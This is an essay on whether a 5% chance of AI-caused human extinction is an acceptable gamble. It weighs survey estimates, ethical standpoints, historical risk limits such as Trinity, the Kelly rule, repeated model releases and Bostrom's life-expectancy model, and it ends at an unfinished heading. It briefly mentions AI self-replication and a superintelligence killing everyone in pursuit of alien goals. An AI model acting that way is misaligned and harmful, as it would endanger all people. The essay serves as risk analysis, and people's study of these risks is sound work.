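# Is a 5% Risk of Human Extinction from AI an Acceptable Gamble?

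## The gamble and four standpoints for judging it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that very capable AI systems will kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. The same systems might also do enormous good. Optimists picture AI curing most diseases, halting ageing and making nearly everyone richer, and many researchers take both possibilities seriously. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). According to the paper's later journal version, 68% of them thought machines that outperform people were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, but 48% of that optimistic group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

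Suppose that building advanced AI carries a 5% chance of killing every human and a 95% chance of a *transformed future*, in which AI that serves people ends most disease and ageing and makes everyone much richer. Whether this gamble is acceptable depends on whose lives one counts and on what would happen if nobody took it.

### Why 5%

The 5% is a stipulation. It has a history, though, and the history explains why it is a natural figure to test. AI Impacts ran its first survey in 2016, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance to a long-run effect that was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The median was 5% again in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*

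"Extremely bad" might include outcomes well short of extinction. To check, AI Impacts added two questions in 2022 about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Its post *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports median answers of 5% and 10%. The post warns that people often misread the 5% median, which is the middle researcher's answer, as meaning that 5% of researchers expect catastrophe.

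In 2023, the general version of the extinction question received 1,321 answers, again with a median of 5%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the mean was 16.2% and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean was far above the median because a minority gave very high figures.

The newest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, was published by AI Impacts in September 2026 from answers collected in December 2024. The median answer to the general question had doubled from 5% to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%, according to a Hungarian press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Researchers disagreed widely. A quarter of the answers were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher, according to the quartiles quoted in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*,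 so the older median of 5% falls well within the range of current opinion. About one in ten invited researchers replied, and people at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

The gamble is also simpler than anything AI Impacts asked about. The survey question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, so a researcher's probability of extinction alone could be lower than the answer they gave. The remaining probability includes outcomes short of paradise. In 2016 the median researcher gave only 20% to an "extremely good" result. A reader commenting on Hanania's article argued that much of the probability people give to survival comes from the chance that AI never becomes superhuman, and that an AI able to cure every disease would be more able to kill us too. Someone who gives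 5% to extinction, and only even odds to AI ever becoming that powerful, has implicitly given 10% to extinction if it does. The 5% in the gamble is the risk once AI is that powerful, so it is more optimistic than a survey answer of 5%.

Still, testing the lower number is useful because a gamble that is unacceptable at 5% is also unacceptable at 10% for anyone who counts extinction as worse than going without AI. Anyone who accepts the gamble at 5% has to redo the calculation for the newer median.

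### Whose lives count

Discussions of the gamble often use two points of view. A forum post, *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents*, contrasts a "selfish" agent, who considers only their own interests, with an "altruistic" one, who counts every future generation as well as the present one. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas.) One commenter objects that the real divide is over how much the long-term future matters. This is a good objection, because someone who cares a great deal about everybody now alive but gives no weight to people who may never be born fits neither description. Using four standpoints separates concern for other people from concern for future generations.

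Someone who takes the *selfish standpoint* counts only the expected length and quality of their own life, where "expected" means the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. They count human extinction as the loss of the rest of their own life and give no weight to the other eight billion deaths.

The *person-affecting standpoint* counts the interests of everyone now alive, but not of people who may never exist. By this standard, the loss from extinction is all the years that some eight billion people had left. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this standpoint in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), and leaves for later work an "impersonal" one that extends to all possible future generations. The person-affecting standpoint is close to the sum of all living people's selfish standpoints, so it and a selfish standpoint will often lead to the same judgment.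 They diverge where people's situations differ. A patient with a year to live and a healthy 20-year-old may want opposite things from AI, and anyone who counts both has to weigh their interests against each other.

On the *species-relative standpoint*, humans and the survival of humanity have special weight, beyond the value of minds in general. If everyone dies, the loss includes the people alive at the time and also humanity itself, its descendants and the work passed down through generations. A flourishing machine civilisation would not make up for that loss, or would do so only in part.

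The *impartial standpoint* gives equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them and whenever they live. From this standpoint, the loss from extinction is all the wellbeing that future humans and other beings would have had, minus whatever wellbeing exists in the world that follows. This subtraction matters a good deal if AI systems can have lives that go well or badly, because it can make human extinction more acceptable from the impartial standpoint than from the species-relative one, even though both take into account much more than the people now alive.

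The four standpoints are ways of valuing outcomes. Someone could find the gamble worth taking from all four and still doubt that anyone has the right to impose it on people who have not consented.

### How good the transformed future has to be

The simplest way to judge the gamble is the *never-build comparison*, which sets it against a world in which nobody ever builds advanced AI. Write p for the chance that AI kills everyone, B for the value of the future without AI, and V for the value of the transformed future. Let extinction count as zero. The gamble is then worth (1 − p) × V on average, and it beats the future without AI when

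(1 − p) × V > B, or equivalently V > B / (1 − p).

At a 5% risk, 1/(1 − p) is 1/0.95, or about 1.053, so the transformed future has to be worth only a little over 5% more than the future without AI. If value is measured in years of life, a person with 40 years left should accept the gamble when a good outcome would give them more than 42.1. Bostrom supposes it would give them about 1,400, far more than required. At the newer survey median of 10%, the required ratio is 1.11, and at 50% it is still only 2.

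The bar is this low because the calculation averages the payoffs and values extinction at zero. A person with *risk aversion*, who prefers a safer prospect to a riskier one with a higher average payoff, will ask for more than 1.053. Zero is the natural value for a strictly selfish person, since being dead brings no further years, good or bad. But few people are selfish in that sense. A parent who dies in an ordinary way leaves children behind, and a scientist or a carpenter leaves work that others can carry on. If everyone dies at once, no children survive and no one is left to continue the work.

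Let extinction count as −D, then, where D measures how much worse it is than merely having no more life of one's own. The gamble is now worth (1 − p) × V − p × D, and the condition becomes

V > (B + p × D) / (1 − p).

We can measure D in units of B, the value of the future without AI. At a 5% risk of extinction, each extra unit of D raises the value that the transformed future has to exceed by one nineteenth of B. The table gives this threshold as a multiple of B (own arithmetic).

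| How far below zero extinction counts | Bar at 5% risk | Bar at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 1 × the future without AI | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| 10 × | 1.58 | 2.22 |
| 100 × | 6.3 | 12.2 |
| 1,000 × | 53.7 | 112.2 |

The parent with 40 years left, who regards the loss of their children as ten times worse than the loss of their own remaining life, needs a good outcome worth about 63 ordinary years instead of 42. Cures for a few major diseases might not be enough, but a real halt to ageing would be, since only a very large penalty can outweigh a benefit that large.

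We get the same condition if we leave extinction at zero instead of penalising it, and add D to both futures in which people survive, because the children live on in both. The parent is more cautious because they already have most of what they care about, would keep it without AI, and would be staking all of it on AI improving the rest.

The table also puts no upper limit on V, and people disagree about whether there is one. Some would say that a life of 1,400 years is worth 35 times a life of 40, while others would say that the first few decades matter most and later centuries add less and less. Suppose a person thinks that no future, however long or rich, could be worth more than twice what they have now. At a 5% risk, they should refuse the gamble if they consider extinction more than 18 times as bad as the future without AI is good. If their limit is ten times what they have now, that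 threshold rises to 170 times.

The impartial standpoint uses the same formula, but B now covers everyone who would ever live in a world without advanced AI, rather than 40 years of one life. It is easy to believe that AI could make the average living person's future 5% better, but much harder to say whether it would make the whole future of life 5% better. People without AI might eventually solve many of the same problems by slower means.

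### The expected toll

A 5% chance of killing eight billion people means an expected 400 million deaths. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* gives the current world population as 8.3 billion, which raises the expected toll to 415 million.

Against this risk, Bostrom weighs the 170,000 people who die every day of disease, ageing and other tragedies. Counting only deaths, the gamble's average toll of 400 million equals about 2,350 days, or roughly six and a half years, of deaths at that rate (own arithmetic).

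The comparison is useful for little more than a sense of scale. The 400 million deaths are an expected toll, since in this gamble AI kills either everybody or nobody. Ordinary deaths also fall mostly on the old, while extinction would kill people of all ages, so at life expectancies without AI, the average victim of extinction would lose more years than the average person who dies ordinarily. The toll also counts only people now alive, so it measures the loss from the person-affecting standpoint but omits the end of humanity, which matters from the species-relative standpoint.

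### Never, or later

The never-build comparison weighs the gamble against an ordinary future, in which people still die of ordinary causes. Bostrom insists on counting these deaths, so he rejects the popular analogy with Russian roulette, in which a player who puts the gun down is safe. He prefers the analogy of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, because the patient would still be in danger from the disease without it.

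But a patient can also wait for a better surgeon. The *delay comparison* is between taking the gamble now and building the same AI later, at a lower risk. Both options could lead to the transformed future, so its benefits, however great, favour going now only because some people would die before a later arrival and because a delay uses up years of that future. The most important question is whether waiting raises or lowers the chance of reaching it.

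Consider a selfish young adult whose *background mortality*, the yearly chance of dying from causes other than AI, is 0.1%. Suppose five years of safety research would cut the risk from AI from 5% to 1%. If AI is built now, this person has a 95% chance of reaching the transformed future. If it is built after the research, they have about a 98.5% chance, allowing for the small risk of dying in the meantime (own arithmetic). They should therefore refuse the gamble today if the transformed future is long enough for five years to be a small part of it. But if the only alternative were never building AI, they should gladly accept the gamble.

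For an individual, a long enough delay can amount to never building. The forum post on selfish and altruistic agents compares AGI today with a 50% chance of extinction to AGI in 70 years with a 1% chance, and suggests that a 55-year-old might rationally choose the first. That person would be 125 at the later launch, so the never-build rule applies to them, and the 50% risk is worth taking if a good outcome is worth more than twice the 15 to 50 years they otherwise expect. For someone who counts all future generations, 70 years is a short wait, so the delay comparison still applies. The post calls taking the 50% risk abhorrent from that point of view. Someone with that view might still accept a 5% risk if the only alternative were a permanent ban and a future without AI would be sufficiently worse.

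On the person-affecting standpoint, each percentage point of extinction risk is roughly equivalent to a little over fifteen months of ordinary deaths, since both amount to 80 million expected deaths (own arithmetic). If AI would end ordinary death the day it arrived, a delay would save lives on balance only if it reduced the risk by more than one percentage point every fifteen months. In practice, cures would take time to reach people, so fewer people would die because of a delay, and a slower reduction in risk would justify it.

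Much of the public argument mixes the two comparisons. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They sound as if they never want it built, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

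## Two risk limits that scientists have named

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) finds one striking precedent for deciding whether to risk everyone's life: the first test of an atomic bomb, code-named Trinity, in July 1945. Some of the physicists behind the bomb had wondered whether it might set fire to the atmosphere. According to a magazine article published 14 years later, Arthur Compton, one of their leaders, would go ahead only if the chance was below about three in a million. In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson named a limit of perhaps 2% for AI, which is several thousand times higher than Compton's but still lower than 5%.

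### Could the air burn?

In a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who headed the bomb project's theoretical division, recalled how the worry began. In 1942 Edward Teller came into an office in Berkeley, where about eight physicists were working, and asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen. At a high enough temperature, two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, which might heat the surrounding air enough to make more nuclei fuse, and so on around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to go and tell Compton, his superior. Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

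Teller later worked through the question in detail with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. For a fire to spread, each new region of air has to produce more energy than it loses. Fusion first heats the nuclei, which pass some of the energy to electrons. The hot electrons radiate it as light, which escapes because air is transparent. The three physicists compared the rates of energy production and loss, using the most dangerous value for any number they were unsure of. For example, they assumed that two nitrogen nuclei would react every time they met.

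Even so, the losses were greater than the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, which they found disquieting, but only a bomb far larger than any then under consideration could heat enough air to matter. In a fireball that big, the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, a process called Compton scattering after the same Arthur Compton.

They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But their last sentence called further work on the subject "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. Häggström stresses that the project went ahead anyway, even though the people in charge did not know, as we do now, that the atmosphere could not have ignited. He sees a similar caveat in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, a model that the company released in 2023. OpenAI judged that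 GPT-4 was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and added that the risks needed further research.

The comparison is a little unfair to the physicists. Häggström dates their report to 1946, a year after the Trinity test, so it is possible that no one at the test had seen its famous caveat. Bethe told Horgan that the matter was "absolutely clear" beforehand, and that his only worry on the day was that a component he had helped design might fail. Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, which Bethe took as a joke to relieve the tension. But in an article for the public in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) called the concern about a chain reaction in air or water "very well taken" and said it needed detailed examination.

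### Three in a million

The limit comes from a 1959 article about Compton by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday supplement. She quoted him as saying that Nazi slavery would be better than a chance of "drawing the final curtain on mankind". In her account, he then decided that the project should proceed only if the calculated chance of vaporising the Earth was less than three in a million, and the calculations put the chance below that limit.

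There are several reasons to doubt this. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is hard to tell how much of an interview took place. Bethe thought that Buck, who had no scientific background, had completely misunderstood Compton. He also suspected that Compton had never seen the calculations and kept worrying long after his colleagues had stopped. The number is uncertain too. Horgan reports that Compton calculated the odds as one in three million, while Nautilus reports that he set three in a million as a condition in advance. Bethe rejected both versions, insisting that "ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

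So perhaps nobody ever applied a limit of three in a million to anything. It is still useful for comparison, because it seems like a number a careful person might choose. A 5% risk is over 16,000 times larger (150,000 times on Horgan's version). If the world ran a three-in-a-million risk every day, the total risk would take about 47 years to reach 5%. With today's population, Compton's limit corresponds to 24,000 expected deaths, and a 5% risk of extinction to 400 million (own arithmetic).

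But a risk limit means little without the prize. By the same break-even reasoning as before, someone who would only just accept a risk p must weigh the loss against the gain in this proportion:

loss / gain = (1 − p) / p.

A limit of three in a million implies that losing everything is about 333,000 times as bad as the gain is good, while a limit of 5% implies a ratio of 19. Someone could hold both limits without contradiction if they thought a transformed future was worth about 17,500 times as much as what the atomic bomb would achieve (own arithmetic). That is a large multiple, but the gain at stake in the Trinity test was modest by comparison. The fear behind the project was that Germany would get the bomb first, and Germany had already surrendered by July 1945.

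### A far stricter limit

The physicist Adrian Kent has argued for a far stricter limit than Compton's. Around 2000, some members of the public worried that new particle colliders might create an exotic form of matter that would consume the Earth. Other physicists replied that similar collisions happen naturally in space all the time, and they used the survival of the Moon and stars to calculate an upper bound on the danger. One group put the bound at two in a hundred million and found this reassuring.

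Kent did not. In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), he multiplied the bound by the six billion people then alive, which gives up to 120 expected deaths. Few people would approve a physics experiment that would kill 120 bystanders. He then calculated that a limit consistent with the rules that already protect the public from radiation would be an extinction risk of about one in a thousand trillion (10⁻¹⁵) per year. This limit gives no weight to future generations, and Kent thought that including them, along with some risk aversion, would justify one many times lower.

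A one-off risk of 5% is 50 trillion times the yearly risk that Kent's comparison allows. There are two objections to his conclusion. The first is that AI might bring much larger benefits, such as a cure for ageing, than a collider, which is expected to produce knowledge about particles. The second, which Häggström raises, is that such tiny probabilities may not belong in this kind of calculation. He works out that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". Yet he doesn't rule out taking the risk on that ground alone, because decision theorists have never agreed on how to handle a very small probability of a very large loss. He also thinks that every time he crosses a street, there is a tiny chance, greater than 10⁻³⁰, that he starts a chain of events ending in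 global catastrophe.

Only the appeal to the prize helps someone defend the gamble. A 5% risk is the chance of rolling a particular number on a 20-sided die, and nobody thinks expected-value reasoning fails at odds of one in 20.

### The Faust parameter

In *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson asked instead how much risk he would accept for something he badly wanted. He wrote it in February 2023, when he was working on AI safety at OpenAI and people kept writing to tell him that the company was gambling with the future of humanity. He imagined later models that could prove the great unproved theorems, find the true quantum theory of gravity and explain consciousness. He then defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as those have answers. He confessed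 that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

By the formula above, a limit of 2% means that Aaronson considered the catastrophe 49 times as bad as learning the answers would be good. He might still accept a 5% risk for a transformed future, because the Faust parameter covers only the answers, while that future also includes an end to most disease and ageing. He did not say how much more risk, if any, he would accept for these added benefits.

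Many readers mistook Aaronson's 2% limit for his estimate of how likely AI was to destroy us. A few weeks later, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he pointed out that he had never said 2% was his estimate. Deciding whether to go ahead requires comparing the estimated risk with the limit. One commenter on the original post had done this correctly. He thought nobody could reasonably put the danger below 30%, so he told Aaronson that a limit of 2% was inconsistent with wanting to go ahead.

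Aaronson's estimate of the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction was also about 2%. In *On being wrong about AI*, he later gave a tongue-in-cheek explanation of the figure. His friends who worried about AI might consider 50% sane and his other friends 0.1%, so he took the geometric mean (the square root of their product, or 2.2%) to make sure that both groups would sneer at him equally. He also said that the estimate covered only the classic story in which a superintelligent machine pursues some alien goal and kills everyone. He gave a much higher probability to an existential catastrophe in which AI was one cause among several.

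His limit and his estimate of the risk were both 2%, so his other reasons matter. One was curiosity, since for the first time people could hold a conversation with something other than a human being. Another was the history of nuclear power. He wrote that the activists who fought it in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were saving the world, but they actually kept it burning fossil fuels. He feared excessive caution because it can have victims too.

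### Rescue from other dangers

Aaronson's most relevant reason for the gamble is his hope that AI could save us from other dangers. Aaronson described himself as a pessimist about climate change, war and the survival of democracy long before the recent progress in AI. He gave AI at least as high a chance of being central to saving humanity as of ending it. Häggström's summary makes this the main argument for the 2% figure and restates the Faust parameter as a limit on the risk from AI development in general. Aaronson defined the parameter more narrowly, but the rescue argument deserves attention whichever risk limit it is used to support.

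If AI can prevent extinction from other causes, that benefit offsets at least part of the 5% risk. Let q be the chance that humanity dies out from something else if nobody builds advanced AI. If a good outcome from AI would remove this danger completely, humanity's chance of survival is 95% with AI and 1 − q without it, so building AI makes extinction less likely whenever q is above 5%. If a good outcome would remove only half of the danger, q has to be above about 9.5% (own arithmetic).

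Aaronson says that even before AI he gave existential catastrophe in the coming century a probability "way higher" than 2%. That might be enough for the rescue argument if he meant extinction, but he has in mind nuclear war, runaway climate change and the collapse of ecosystems, which could wreck civilisation without killing everybody. He imagines survivors, whereas losing the AI gamble would leave none. For the rescue argument to work at 5%, these other dangers must carry a substantial chance of killing everyone, and it is much harder to believe that this chance is above 5%.

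It is also an argument against never building AI, but it has much less force against waiting. If the other dangers add up to 10% over a century, a ten-year delay exposes us to a risk of roughly 1%. If the delay cut the risk from AI from 5% to 1%, waiting would be safer by about three percentage points.

### Betting everything

The blogger Scott Alexander agreed with much of Aaronson's post, including the part about nuclear power. But he objected that a civilisation should make many bets on technology and should not stake everything on one, however good the odds. He based this on the *Kelly rule*, a formula for how much of one's money to put on a favourable bet.

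Alexander imagines a casino where a gambler with $1,000 can bet on a coin flip every day, double or nothing, and has a 75% chance of guessing right. Each dollar staked returns $1.50 on average, so betting everything every day gives the highest average wealth, about $7,600 after five flips. But that average comes from a 24% chance of having $32,000 and a 76% chance of having nothing. According to the Kelly rule, the fraction to stake is

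f = w − (1 − w) / b,

where w is the chance of winning and b is the profit on each dollar staked. Here w is 0.75 and b is 1, so the gambler should bet half of their money each time. They will grow richer more slowly on average, but they will never be wiped out.

With a 95% chance of winning, the rule gives a stake of 0.95 − 0.05/b, which never exceeds 95%, however large the prize (own arithmetic). But humanity can't stake only 95% of itself, because AI in this gamble kills either everyone or nobody. Nuclear power was different, in Alexander's view, because the world could have survived another Chernobyl or two and still benefited overall.

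Whether the rule should guide a bet that happens only once is less clear. The usual defence is that over many rounds, a gambler who follows the rule will almost certainly end up richer than one who follows any other fixed strategy, but this doesn't apply to a single bet. The forum essay *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* lists the appeal to repeated bets among several bad arguments for the rule. It argues that the rule depends instead on valuing every doubling of money equally, so that going from $1,000 to $2,000 is worth as much as going from $1 million to $2 million. Anyone who values money this way should follow the rule even for one bet, but other people have no particular reason to.

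Under the same way of valuing money, each halving of wealth hurts as much as the one before, so losing everything is infinitely bad. *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards*, another forum essay, argues that this is absurd for people, since a young doctor with no savings and a little student debt is not suffering infinitely. Extinction fits the word "ruin" better than an empty bank account does, because nobody can recover from it. But if we counted extinction as infinitely bad, we could not accept even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it, or cross the street in Häggström's example.

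Alexander doesn't go that far. He accepts that the first vaccination carried some absurdly small chance of killing everyone, and he says that a world where nobody ever tried to build AI would be pretty depressing. So we can't use the Kelly rule to find the limit. The objection is right that extinction should count as much worse than an ordinary loss, but a large but finite penalty already accounts for that, and we still have to decide how large it should be.

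### One release after another

Repeating the gamble matters more than the Kelly rule. Alexander notes that if we tried ten technologies that each had even odds of killing everyone, we would have one chance in 1,024 of surviving them all. Häggström applies the same reasoning to AI models. If Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, found a 2% risk acceptable for releasing GPT-5, he would presumably find it acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7 too, and so would his competitors for their own models. After a few dozen releases, Häggström says, our species would more likely be extinct than alive.

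The table shows how fast this happens if the risk from each release is independent of the others (own arithmetic).

| Risk per release | Chance of surviving 10 | Chance of surviving 50 | Releases until survival falls below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 14 |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 35 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 693 |
| 3 in a million | 99.997% | 99.985% | about 231,000 |

Independence is a strong assumption, because surviving one risk can show that the next is smaller. If physicists before the Trinity test had really put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, a second bomb of the same kind would not have added another three in a million. The first explosion would have shown whether nitrogen burns in those conditions. Some of the risk from AI may be like this. If people are unsure whether a certain way of training AI produces systems that turn on them, and a very capable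 system trained that way turns out to be harmless, they should worry less about the next one.

But a new AI model differs from a second bomb of the same kind, because companies release new models that can do more than the old ones. A model that was too weak to take over the world gives us little evidence about one that is strong enough. The risk per release could even rise. The total risk from a series of releases at 5% each therefore lies between 5%, if everything depends on one unknown fact, and the much higher figures in the table or beyond.

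The sensible remedy is to set the limit for the whole series. If humanity accepted a total risk of 5% over 35 independent releases, each could carry a risk of only about 0.15%. For a total of 2%, the limit for each would be less than 0.06% (own arithmetic). The 5% in the gamble must also be a total, because a developer who applies it to each model accepts a far higher risk overall.

### One person's limit, everyone's risk

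Häggström declines to give a number for his own Faust parameter, saying only that it is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He describes Aaronson's proposal as treating the acceptable risk as a matter of individual judgement. These judgements are bound to differ because people want different things, even though the same catastrophe would kill them all. A mathematician may be willing to risk a great deal to see the Riemann hypothesis proved. Someone who has never heard of it and would be just as happy not knowing gains nothing from the proof, so the risk they would accept for it is zero.

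A personal limit can justify some personal choices. It gave Aaronson a reason to keep working at OpenAI as long as he thought the danger was no greater than 2%, and it would have given him a reason to leave if he had come to agree with his commenter. It also shows how one thoughtful person weighs knowledge against survival. But it can't show that the risk is acceptable to a neighbour who weighs them differently, just as a mountaineer's willingness to risk death on a climb doesn't permit them to put strangers in the same danger.

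When people asked what gave OpenAI the right to unleash its technology, Aaronson wrote that nobody had authorised earlier entrepreneurs to unleash the printing press, electricity or the car, which also caused gigantic upheavals. This is a reasonable defence of the chatbots of early 2023, which had not yet killed anyone as far as he knew. It works less well for technology with a 5% chance of killing everyone, because people could campaign for safeguards such as speed limits after the car arrived, which would be impossible after extinction.

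Averaging everyone's limits would not solve the problem either, because people whose limits fall below the average would still be part of a gamble they reject. Adopting the lowest limit would give the most fearful person on Earth a veto, which is one of the difficulties Häggström raises about asking for everyone's consent. If Buck's story is true, Compton chose a limit so low that hardly anyone would have objected to it, whereas a great many people would object to 5%.

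## Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

Aaronson set his 2% limit by asking himself how badly he wanted answers, whereas Bostrom calculates a limit by counting years of life. In his model, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would lengthen the average life of people now alive as long as the risk of it killing them was below about 97%. A 5% risk is well below that limit. The model takes only a few lines, so we can check which assumptions the answer depends on.

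### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom's *go/no-go model* compares launching superintelligence immediately with never building it. He assumes that without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. To get this figure, he subtracts the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from the global life expectancy at birth, roughly 73, and rounds the result.

Bostrom assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could restore people to youthful health and keep them there. In developed countries, a healthy person in their early twenties has about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, mostly from external causes rather than disease. If that chance never rose with age, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

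If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or equivalently x < 97%.

The exact length of the longer life hardly changes the limit. Bostrom gives a range of 0.05% to 0.08% for the annual death rate of healthy young adults, which gives 1,250 to 2,000 years of life and a limit between 96.8% and 98% (own arithmetic). He considers 1,400 years conservative because AI might also prevent accidents and infections, and because he leaves out more radical ideas such as copying minds onto computers.

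The general version also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before the launch and m₁ the chance after a successful one, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. With a constant yearly risk, life expectancy is 1/m, so launching is worthwhile when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

If life after the launch were twice as good as life now, the highest acceptable risk would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%. Even if AI added no years of life, making life 5.3% better would be enough to offset a 5% risk (own arithmetic).

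At a 5% risk, the average person loses two expected years of life (5% of the 40 remaining) and gains about 1,290 (95% of the extra 1,360). The gamble would break even if a successful launch added only 2.1 years. Bostrom also considers a case in which AI never solves ageing and adds only 20 years. The highest tolerable risk is then 1 − 40/60, or 33%, more than six times the risk in the gamble.

These figures are averages across people as well as across outcomes. A launch that gave 1,400-year lives to one person in 650, and nothing to anybody else, would still break even at a 5% risk (own arithmetic). In a related footnote, Bostrom lets x be the share of humanity that dies. His readers have argued over this footnote because it bears on whether a gain to some people can justify the loss to others.

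### Years that count for less

So far a year of life in the 31st century counts as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and Bostrom models this with a yearly discount rate, ρ. At a rate of 3%, a year of life counts for about 3% less with every year that one has to wait for it. We can add ρ to both death rates in his formula:

x < 1 − q₀ × (m₁ + ρ) / (q₁ × (m₀ + ρ)).

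At a 3% discount rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth as much as 32.6 undiscounted years, because anything more than a century away counts for almost nothing. The 40 years that people already expect are worth 18.2. The highest acceptable risk of extinction therefore falls from 97% to 44%. At Bostrom's high rate of 5%, it falls to 32% (own arithmetic).

People may also value each extra year less than the one before, whenever it comes. To allow for this, Bostrom uses a standard formula from economics, *constant relative risk aversion*, in which the value of a life of length L is proportional to L^(1 − γ). The larger γ is, the faster extra years lose value. He sets γ to 0.26, a middle figure from studies in health economics. A 1,400-year life is then worth about 14 times as much as a 40-year life, instead of 35 times, and the limit is 93%.

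The table shows the tolerable risk under each assumption for a launch that brings 1,400 years of life and for one that brings 60 (calculated here from Bostrom's formulas).

| Assumption | Good outcome brings 1,400 years | Good outcome brings 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 33% |
| 3% yearly discount rate | 44% | 15% |
| Diminishing value, γ = 0.26 | 93% | 26% |
| Both | 35% | 11% |

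Even under the harshest combination in the table, a 5% risk is acceptable. But that result depends partly on Bostrom's assumption that people have a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which makes the gamble look better once we discount future years. Under this assumption, many people die soon and others live for a very long time, whereas real deaths cluster in old age. If everyone would instead live for exactly 40 more years without AI, the limit falls to 28% at a 3% discount rate, and a 7% rate is enough to bring it down to 5%. With his constant death rate, the discount rate would have to be 46% to bring the limit that low. Real mortality lies between these two patterns, so a very impatient person might reasonably refuse the gamble, unless they also expected AI to make life much better.

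Stronger curvature could also reverse the result. Someone who values immediate death at zero should refuse a 5% risk only if 40 more years would give them at least 95% of the value of 1,400 years. In Bostrom's formula, this requires a γ of about 0.986, nearly four times his middle figure. At γ = 1, the formula becomes logarithmic, as in the Kelly rule, and no risk of immediate death is acceptable.

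A γ of 0.26 implies that a person with 40 years left would accept a 40% chance of dying today in exchange for 40 more years. Bostrom says that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Most of those who would refuse the coin flip would probably refuse at 40% too, and some at 5%.

Suppose someone would accept at most a 1% risk of immediate death to double their remaining life, and the same risk for each further doubling. Going from 40 years to 1,400 takes a little over five doublings, so their limit for the whole increase is almost exactly 5% (own arithmetic). Such a preference is cautious but hardly absurd. The health-economics studies presumably covered lives of ordinary length, so they provide little evidence about how people would value living beyond 1,000 years.

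A more extreme view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" stance, is that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. A 30-year-old who is confident of reaching 70 anyway would gain nothing from a longer life, so AI would have to improve the next 40 years by more than 5.3% to justify the 5% risk.

He rejects this stance because it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that people over 70 still want to live, but it doesn't show how much they would want to be alive in the year 2900.

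### When extinction is worse than one's own death

In Bostrom's model, extinction costs each person the rest of their own life and nothing more. If we add the penalty D for extinction from the first section, with V for the good outcome and B for life without AI, the tolerable risk becomes

x < (V − B) / (V + D).

When every year counts equally, D reverses the result at 5% only if a person considers the additional loss from extinction about 645 times as bad as losing their own remaining 40 years. If a successful launch adds only 20 years, the threshold falls to 8.5 times. With the full 1,400 years and a 3% discount rate, it is 14 times, and including diminishing value as well lowers it to about nine (own arithmetic).

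These numbers are much more ordinary. Someone who loves several people and cares about the survival of their country, language or life's work could easily think that the end of all of these would be ten times as bad as their own death.

Concern for other people alive today does not by itself add to D. A mother who cares about her son as much as herself should count his death as a second loss, but she should also count the 1,400 years he would gain if the launch went well. Her possible loss and possible gain both double, so the tolerable risk stays the same. Concern for people now alive changes the limit only if they have less to gain than she does. To lower the limit, she has to care about something that would survive without AI and that AI would not greatly improve, such as the existence of later generations. On a strict person-affecting view, D is therefore zero, as it is for a selfish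 person.

### Surgery and Russian roulette

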